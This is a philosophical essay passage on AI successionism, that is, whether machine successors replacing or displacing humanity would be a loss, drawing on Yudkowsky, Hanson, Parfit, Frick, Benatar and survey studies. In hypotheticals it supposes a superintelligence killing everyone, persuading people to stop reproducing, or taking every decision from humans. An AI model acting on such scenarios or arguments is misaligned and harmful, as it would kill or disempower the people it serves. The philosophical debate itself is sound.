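His argument depends on how values combine. Suppose a world scores from 0 to 1 on each of ten things that people value. A world that scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but nothing if its worth is their product. Small errors also compound when scores multiply. A world that scores 0.9 on all ten is worth 0.9^10, or 0.35, and with fifty values it would be worth 0.005. Yudkowsky says there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the world worthless, but he doesn't say this of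 every value.

His main example is boredom. An AI that had every human value except this one would work out which hour of experience is best, perhaps a dinner with close friends, and give everybody that hour again and again for billions of years. It might try many experiences first, but it would stop trying new ones once it was sure of its favourite.

Whether this future is worthless depends on whose measure applies. Suppose that for a human being, each repetition of the dinner is worth 10 per cent less than the one before. However many dinners follow, their total worth never exceeds

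1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

or ten times that of the first. For minds that never get bored, a thousand dinners are worth a thousand. A hedonist would count the thousand, because every dinner feels as good as the first. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the further premise that variety matters even to minds that don't miss it. Many people believe this, which is partly why Nozick's experience machine and the Idler put them off.

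Other human values don't seem fragile in this way. A world without music would lose something, but people who were born deaf can have excellent lives. Alexander separates the features of human life that almost any goal would produce from those that may be accidents. Even a machine devoted to making paperclips would study physics, since physics would help it make more. But it might have no use for art, if art arose from people's desire to show off, or for music, which he thinks is a by-product of how human brains work. He worries most that consciousness might disappear, which he says would perhaps be a total loss.

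Most successionists want to preserve consciousness too, and they could add variety to the list of things to preserve. The argument from fragility would then support careful design rather than keeping humans. Its defenders can reply that nobody has the full list. If one forgotten item could spoil everything, it would be wise to leave people in charge, because they would notice that something was missing even if they hadn't thought to list it.

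In 2009 many theorists imagined that programmers would write an AI's goals by hand, so it was easy to imagine them accidentally leaving out boredom. Such an accident is less likely now that language models learn from human writing, though a model can learn about a value without acting on it.

### Hanson on the drift of human values

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky for years, argues that humanity's biological descendants will not share today's values either. Values have changed a great deal since the Middle Ages, and he expects them to keep changing. If unfamiliar values make a future worthless, then humanity's future will be worthless with or without AI.

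In a simple model, each generation keeps a fraction r of the previous one's values, so the overlap with today's values after n generations is rⁿ. If r is 0.97, the overlap is 54 per cent after 20 generations, or about 500 years, and under 5 per cent after 100 generations. An AI that started with a 54 per cent overlap would bring about 500 years of drift at once, and would differ from our distant descendants only in the speed of the change.

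But human values may not drift without limit. Suppose a fraction f of them depends on inherited biology and stays fixed. The overlap is then

f + (1 − f)·rⁿ

With f = 0.4, it never falls below 40 per cent. There is some evidence for such a floor. Readers still understand why Achilles grieves for his friend in the *Iliad*, which is about 2,700 years old. An AI would have no floor unless its training supplied one. But genetic engineering could remove the human floor, so this difference might not last.

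Drift is also a problem for Yudkowsky. If value were extremely fragile, a Roman who could see the present should judge it nearly worthless. He might miss his gods and his slaves, but he would recognise weddings, jokes and good meals, and he would probably not call it empty. Yudkowsky can answer that people changed their minds about slavery partly through arguments a Roman could have followed, and that he wants the future to inherit both our morals and this way of revising them. That answer justifies some human drift, but it would equally justify drift in a machine that revised its values in the same way.

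Another advantage of slow change is that each generation raises the next and can object to what it sees. Page expected people to merge with machines, which might preserve some of this continuity. Alexander doubts that people will merge with machines by default. Surgeons could already implant tools in people's arms, he argues, but doing so is a terrible idea. He adds that for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but the human partner no longer adds anything. Mergers between people and AI might likewise be competitive for only a short time.

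Hanson concludes that people should worry less about whether machines share their values than about whether humans and machines obey the same laws. Similarly, a pensioner who retires abroad doesn't need her neighbours to share her religion if the courts protect her savings.

### Who may impose succession

Someone who thinks M would be better than H and feels no special loyalty to humans can still believe that no group may bring M about against people's will.

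One reason to protect human preferences is that those who override them might be wrong. Suppose that replacing humanity with machines would be a disaster, and that each of 20 companies could do it. If each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that it would be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. A single mistaken company could then decide for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If most of the 20 had to agree, the chance of disaster would fall below one in a billion. That figure assumes the companies' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when their staff read the same essays, but requiring agreement would still help.

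A second reason comes from impartiality. If someone who takes the universal standpoint imposes succession on eight billion people who reject it, she gives her own judgement about value more weight than all of theirs. She may reply that her judgement is right, but each of them would say the same of their own.

A third argument for protecting human preferences is based on rights. Alexander holds that the basic rights to life, liberty and property override questions about which species is superior, and says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if it didn't want to use force. Shiller also rules out replacing humans by force.

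Nobody asked for universal consent before building factories or printing books, as a successionist might point out, but those changes left people alive to object and, within limits, to reverse course. Once conscious machines exist, the argument protects them too. Because they could outvote humanity, people would need rights that no majority may remove.

Such rights would matter even if AI systems did exactly what most people wanted. One reader of Panickssery's essay suggested that most humans might decide, after long reflection, that having an unenhanced child is a form of abuse, in which case Panickssery's family would need protection from other humans.

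Another reader proposed giving people with ordinary hopes, for their families and friends, everything within a billion light years, and giving people with more cosmic ambitions the rest. If settlers could reach 10 billion light years, the first group would get a thousandth of the volume, which is still millions of galaxies. A third reader thought such bargains often fail, because people also care about what happens in the other region. Someone horrified by factory farms won't be content just because another part of the universe is full of vegans.

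### What surveys have asked

Successionists would have an easier case if most people agreed with them, but the best-known polls are about danger, not succession. Truthdig cites an American survey in which 55 per cent were very or somewhat worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either at all or until it is proven safe and controllable. Neither result shows what people would think of a successor that was safe, conscious and happy. A useful survey would have separate questions on whether such a successor could be valuable, whether the respondent would want it to replace humanity, and whether anyone would be entitled to bring that about without a vote.

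In public, the experts also argue mostly about questions other than whether human preferences deserve special protection. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

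Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and what people say in an interview may not be what they think. The study also found that speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual claims. Koçak and colleagues infer that speakers think these judgements are uncontroversial, and warn that the speakers may be wrong. Page and Musk had been friends for more than a decade before they discovered that they disagreed about one such judgement.

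## What would be lost if humanity ended or lost its place

Page and Musk could both have condemned the killing of eight billion people and still disagreed about whether anything else would be lost. Someone who objects only to the killing would not object if humanity died out peacefully, but someone who also wants humans to continue existing would, unless perhaps machines could take their place.

### Going extinct and being extinct

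Torres bases a classification on the difference between "Going Extinct", the process by which humanity ends, and "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Similarly, someone may fear the pain of dying but not being dead, or may fear both. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will, but people disagree about whether being extinct would be bad.

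- Equivalence views: extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Example: if everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a comfortable life, nothing bad would have happened.
- Further-loss views: the absence of humans is an additional loss. Example: the same peaceful ending would be a tragedy, because nobody would ever write music again.
- Pro-extinctionist views: the absence of humans would be better than their continued existence. Example: the same ending would be good, because no child would ever again die of cancer.

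If G is the badness of going extinct and L is the badness of being extinct, the total is

G + L

On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in dying out. Further-loss views hold that humanity's absence afterwards is an additional loss, while pro-extinctionist views count that absence as a benefit. Machine successors could reduce the loss from humanity's absence, but not the harm of dying out, because people would still have suffered and died. On equivalence views, successors therefore could not make extinction less bad.

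Torres applies the classification to a scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone within a week, by means nobody understands, and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own goals. Torres doubts this will happen. All three camps condemn the killing, apart from a few pro-extinctionists such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which wants to wipe out humanity with engineered germs. Further-loss theorists also object to the loss of everything humanity would have gone on to do. Most pro-extinctionists think the killing would be terrible but that the world would improve once the last person was dead.

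If the superintelligence instead persuaded everyone to stop having children, the three camps would have no killing to condemn, and they would disagree as they do about any other peaceful end to humanity.

Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, but doesn't think this makes extinction a minor matter. Eight billion deaths are more than anyone can imagine. The victims would also lose the ordinary comfort of telling each other that it's not the end of the world.

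Even if all eight billion people died, whether L arises could depend on how extinction or humanity is defined. Salon called an extinction "final" only if it left no successors. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone would be part of humanity, so humanity would not be extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who give great weight to the long-term future, count only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Torres remarks that if the killer counted as part of humanity, its crime would be more like genocide than the killing of all humanity.

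### What the last generation could object to

The contractualist account of extinction, which Elizabeth Finneron-Burns published in 2017, is a form of equivalence view about right and wrong. She considers four things that might make it wrong to cause or allow extinction:

1. Many people who would have had good lives will never exist.
2. Intelligent life and civilisation will be lost.
3. People alive at the time may suffer pain or die early.
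4. People alive at the time may become depressed or find their lives empty.

Under contractualism, the only objections that count are those somebody could reasonably make. People who never exist have no interests to defend, so the absence of future people is not an objection to extinction. The loss of civilisation counts only if it is a loss to somebody. The remaining objections are the harms to people who are alive.

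Machine successors could not weaken the third objection, but they could weaken the fourth if the last humans took comfort from knowing that someone would finish their work. The machines' happiness is no reason to create them, just as the happiness of future humans is no reason to have children.

This account protects living people well, but it permits an ending that many would find shocking. If everyone agreed to let humanity die out because raising children is tiring, nobody could object, so on this account nobody would have done wrong. Sidgwick disagreed, writing that a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes".

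### The lost future

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and humanity might then last for a very long time. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

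The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that human extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives, assuming humanity would otherwise last another 10 million years with a steady population of five billion and an average lifetime of 100 years. That is 62,500 future people for every person now alive. Followers of Bostrom's reasoning put the number at 10^58 or more if people also settled other galaxies and ran digital minds on enormous computers.

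Such estimates depend on humanity surviving its other dangers. If each century brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction from some other cause, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, and Sagan's estimate falls from 500 trillion people to 500 billion. That is still about 60 times the present population. The argument also depends on the disputed premise that it is a loss when a happy person never exists.

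If that premise is true, machines with good lives would fully make up for the loss of future welfare. Nearly all of the 10^58 lives are digital, so anyone who uses that number to explain why human extinction would be terrible is mostly counting lives that are not biologically human.

In other versions of the argument, more than happiness would be lost. Parfit described people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about the sum of happiness, and the greatest achievements in these areas may lie ahead. The philosopher Toby Ord adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. The blissful Idler could replace the lost happiness, but it would discover nothing and do nothing for a moral reason. Only machines that were scientists, artists and moral agents could make up for all these losses.

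### Experiments on Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced his 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers then asked those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

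The experiment included 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, each of whom saw one of five versions. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, participants were reminded that survivors could recover and have a long future. In a fourth, they were told that humanity, if it survived, would reach a future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater.

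| Version | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

Every change from the plain version was statistically significant except sterility in the American sample. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the plain and utopia versions, the shares were 37 per cent for the plain version and 77 per cent for the utopia version. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the shares were 86 and 95 per cent.

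Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The results fit this explanation, though participants may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted.

The plain version doesn't show that most people hold an equivalence view. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. If L is the further loss from extinction, measured in deaths, the difference between 80 and 100 per cent is greater only when

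1.6 billion + L > 6.4 billion, or L > 4.8 billion

A participant could think that being extinct is as bad as four billion deaths and still give the majority answer. The percentages also leave out most pro-extinctionists, because anyone who ranked total extinction as better than the death of 80 per cent did not get the second question. In the plain British version, 17 per cent of participants did not give the expected ranking.

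The original team ran the American and student replications itself. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither, but did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent. In each of two American samples and one Chinese sample (579 people in all), 66 to 70 per cent answered "bad" and 6 to 9 per cent "good". Schubert and colleagues had earlier found that 78 per cent of a sample of 183 Americans called extinction bad, but those participants could not answer "neither".

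The reasons that participants in the newer surveys endorsed most strongly included the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress, and the duty to protect future generations. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This evidence that many people believe in a further loss is stronger than the evidence against it from the 2019 comparison. But participants didn't treat the loss as overwhelming. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, a short course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its severity did not make people give preventing extinction a higher priority.

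Surveys like these can show what people believe, which considerations change their minds, and whether the public would support a policy. They can't establish how bad extinction would be, and they don't show a stable majority opinion either, since a few sentences about utopia raised the British figure from 23 to 77 per cent. If people answered the plain question as they did because they had forgotten about the future, their answers are weak evidence of how much the future matters. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. That could mean that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view, but people who are good at puzzles may differ from others in many ways.

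None of these questions mentioned successors. Researchers could add a version in which everyone dies and happy machines enjoy the utopia. If the share then fell back towards its level in the plain version, that would suggest that many participants had been thinking about a good future rather than a human one.

### The value of humanity itself

In a 2017 paper, Johann Frick argues that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to anyone. He points to its capacity for complex language and rational thought, its response to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. In his view, this value gives people a reason to keep humanity alive and flourishing.

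Frick argues that people can cherish something and want it to last without wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, wants it to survive but doesn't want a second one. This view explains why it might matter how long humanity lasts, as well as how many people live. If the only aim were to have more happy people, a trillion living at once would be as good as a trillion spread over many ages.

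In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns points out that the Sphinx can last on its own, while people die. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees grow. So Frick has to explain what humanity is and how its value differs from that of individual humans.

She tests the simplest answer, that humanity is all living humans, on three imaginary cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a couple who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everybody lives a wretched life under a tyranny or in a ruined climate. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but without most of what people hope for when they hope humanity will survive.

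Frick adds his own case, in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of earlier generations. He thinks much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost in that case too.

Finneron-Burns recognises that if humanity consists of abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Machines that reasoned, made art and responded to moral reasons could then carry it on. Frick's disconnected generations suggest that the machines should also know human history and see their own work as continuing it. A machine civilisation that deleted its records of humanity would not meet this condition, whatever its abilities and achievements.

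Someone who loves the Sphinx would not accept a finer statue in its place. If humanity is valuable in the same way, as a particular thing with a particular past, machines with the same abilities would replace it rather than continue it. Frick's list of capacities is easier to apply to machine successors than his talk of cherishing.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo rejects adding a value for humanity itself to the welfare of future people. Anyone who adds it has to decide how much welfare it is worth. Suppose ten billion people could keep the species going for another century only by living at a welfare level of 20 instead of 60. If humanity's own value justifies that, it may also justify a level of 10, or 5. Frick limits the problem by requiring humanity to flourish, but then the case for its survival depends largely on how well people's lives go.

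### What people want from those who come later

Samuel Scheffler thinks humanity would lose things people already care about. He predicts that people facing extinction would despair, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Extinction would end everything that depends on human activity, and his examples are singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness.

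On this account, the size of the loss depends on which of the things people value the machines preserve. If machines sang and told jokes but had no families, people who loved music would have lost less than people who loved Christmas with their cousins. Danaher's robots, which are designed to share human values, would preserve most of what people value, while an automated PepsiCo would preserve very little of it.

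The philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would also inflict a "second death" on everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them. Machines could preserve their memory better than human descendants, who forget almost everyone within a few generations. But even a perfect archive seems a poor kind of remembrance if no conscious being ever consults it.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, doubts that these losses matter from an impersonal standpoint. Humanity will end sometime, and he argues that from such a standpoint it makes no difference exactly when. Delaying the end from 100 years to 10,000 would change who suffers as the last generation, but it would not prevent that suffering. Delay would be an improvement if more happy lives made the world better, as the total view holds. Someone who rejects that view needs another reason to prefer that humanity last longer.

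Lenman argues that people have personal reasons to want humanity to continue. They want successors who will think about them and their work, and children to whom they can leave something they value. In his view, these desires are a central part of a good life and need no cosmic purpose to justify them, though they can become unhealthy in excess.

Whether machines would be acceptable successors then depends on the person. A mathematician might be delighted to think of machines extending her proofs, but machine successors would not console a man who hopes for grandchildren. Because their reasons are personal, an impartial judge can't tell either of them that they ought to feel differently.

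### Benatar's case for an empty world

David Benatar thinks there would be nothing to make good. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues as follows.

1. Pain is bad and pleasure is good for someone who exists.
2. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
3. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives someone who exists.
4. A person who never comes into existence therefore avoids something bad and misses nothing.
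5. So coming into existence is always a harm.

Benatar concludes that the sooner people stop having children, the better. He does not want to kill anyone, because people who already exist usually have an interest in going on living.

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but few think they have a duty to create a child merely because it would be happy. The argument's second and third steps explain this difference, but they also imply that a life of 90 blissful years and one pinprick harms the person who lives it, which is very hard to believe. Another explanation for the difference is that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit.

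Other pro-extinctionists rely on facts about the world. Torres mentions the 25,000 people who die every day from hunger and related illnesses, and the damage people do to other species. These reasons would weaken if people ended hunger and protected nature. They are also compatible with replacing people with machines that never go hungry, though an environmentalist would gain nothing if those machines covered the forests with solar panels.

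On Benatar's view, conscious machine successors would make extinction worse, because creating them would harm every one of them. He should therefore prefer an empty planet to 100 billion conscious machines at 80, though he would have no such objection to unconscious ones. Most successionists, by contrast, think succession is worthwhile only if the machines have experiences.

The label "pro-extinctionist" can hide this disagreement. If extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*, the label fits both Benatar, who wants nobody to follow us, and Shiller, who wants better beings to replace us. Torres notes that some further-loss theorists also count as pro-extinctionists under that narrow definition, because they want posthumans to replace the species.

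### Four endings compared

Consider four possible futures.

- Painless end, no successor: everyone freely chooses to have no children, lives comfortably and dies of old age, and nothing follows.
- Painless end, flourishing machines: the same happens, but conscious machines go on to live excellent lives.
- Comfort without power: humans live well for as long as anyone can foresee, but machines make every important decision.
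- Gradual change by choice: over many generations, people freely replace parts of themselves until nothing biological is left.

The table shows what each view would count as lost, assuming that nobody is deceived or forced in the two painless endings.

| View | Painless end, no successor | Painless end, flourishing machines | Comfort without power | Gradual change by choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
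| Equivalence, including contractualism | nothing | nothing | whatever living people lose | nothing |
| Future welfare | almost everything | nothing; perhaps a gain | nothing, if the machines flourish | nothing; perhaps a gain |
| Humanity's own value (Frick) | humanity | disputed | its flourishing, at least in part | little, if abilities and history survive |
| Survival of what people value (Scheffler) | almost everything | whatever the machines don't continue | people's part in continuing it | whatever people give up on the way |
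| Local and personal concern | successors, for those who want them | less, for those who accept machines as heirs | some of what people hoped to leave behind | little, if each generation accepts the next |
| Benatar | nothing; the best outcome | nothing, but creation harms the machines | nothing, but births continue to do harm | nothing, but new lives continue to do harm |

If machines instead killed everyone painlessly in their sleep, the killing would be wrong on all six views, because it would cut short billions of lives against people's will. On the total view, the result could still be better than human survival if the machines' welfare was great enough. On the other views, it is harder to argue that the machines' happiness would make up for the deaths.

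### What displacement costs when nobody dies

Torres's classification does not apply to the third future, because humanity survives in it. Butler thought people in this position might be as well off as pampered horses and dogs. If welfare is only comfort, nothing is lost, but there are several reasons to think something is.

One loss would be freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, even if he never does. Humans living comfortably under machines would depend on them in the same way. They could not dismiss the machines even if they all agreed to. Most people today have very little influence individually, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election, but voters acting together can dismiss a government.

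Their comfort would also be insecure. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that the machines would stop supporting humans, the chance of that support lasting 100 centuries would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Humans who kept power could still destroy themselves. If the chance of that were 2 per cent per century, only about 13 per cent of such civilisations would last as long, so someone who cared only about survival might prefer to depend on the machines.

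Displacement would change what people can achieve, though not necessarily what they can enjoy. Millions still play chess, long after computers became unbeatable, because the point of a game is to play it. But medical research is meant to cure people, so a scientist who spends 20 years on a disease that a machine could cure in an afternoon is doing something more like a hobby. Scheffler's examples of singing and friendship would survive displacement, but many people would no longer believe that others need their work.

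Dependence could eventually damage people's abilities too. In one version of Finneron-Burns's second case, people rely so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. If humanity consists of its abilities, humanity could then end while ten billion comfortable people were still alive.

These losses are smaller if people can take back the power they hand over. A patient who lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation gets her authority back when she wakes up. A generation that permanently handed power to machines would also be deciding for its grandchildren, who might be the first to want it back. Contractualists could object on the grandchildren's behalf because the grandchildren, unlike people who never exist, would have to live with the result.

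### Becoming machines by choice

In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres calls the fourth future "phyletic extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new, posthuman species. On most views this is the easiest of the four to accept, because nobody dies early, each generation knows and raises the next, and humans never hand the world to strangers. But a person who wants the biological species to survive still loses it, even if every step was voluntary.

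People could also lose something without noticing. Suppose one of the replaced parts was necessary for consciousness, but its substitute produced exactly the same behaviour. The people who received it would still tell their friends they felt fine, and their friends would have no reason to refuse the same operation. Even a slow transition would not help people correct this mistake, because they could not detect it.

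The choice may not stay voluntary either. If people with electronic brains work a thousand times faster, employers will stop hiring anyone else, and the wage ceiling will apply to those who keep their biological brains. Parents who would rather leave their children unchanged might then pay for the operation so that their children could earn a living. To keep the change voluntary, a society would have to make sure that people who refused it could still afford to live and raise families.
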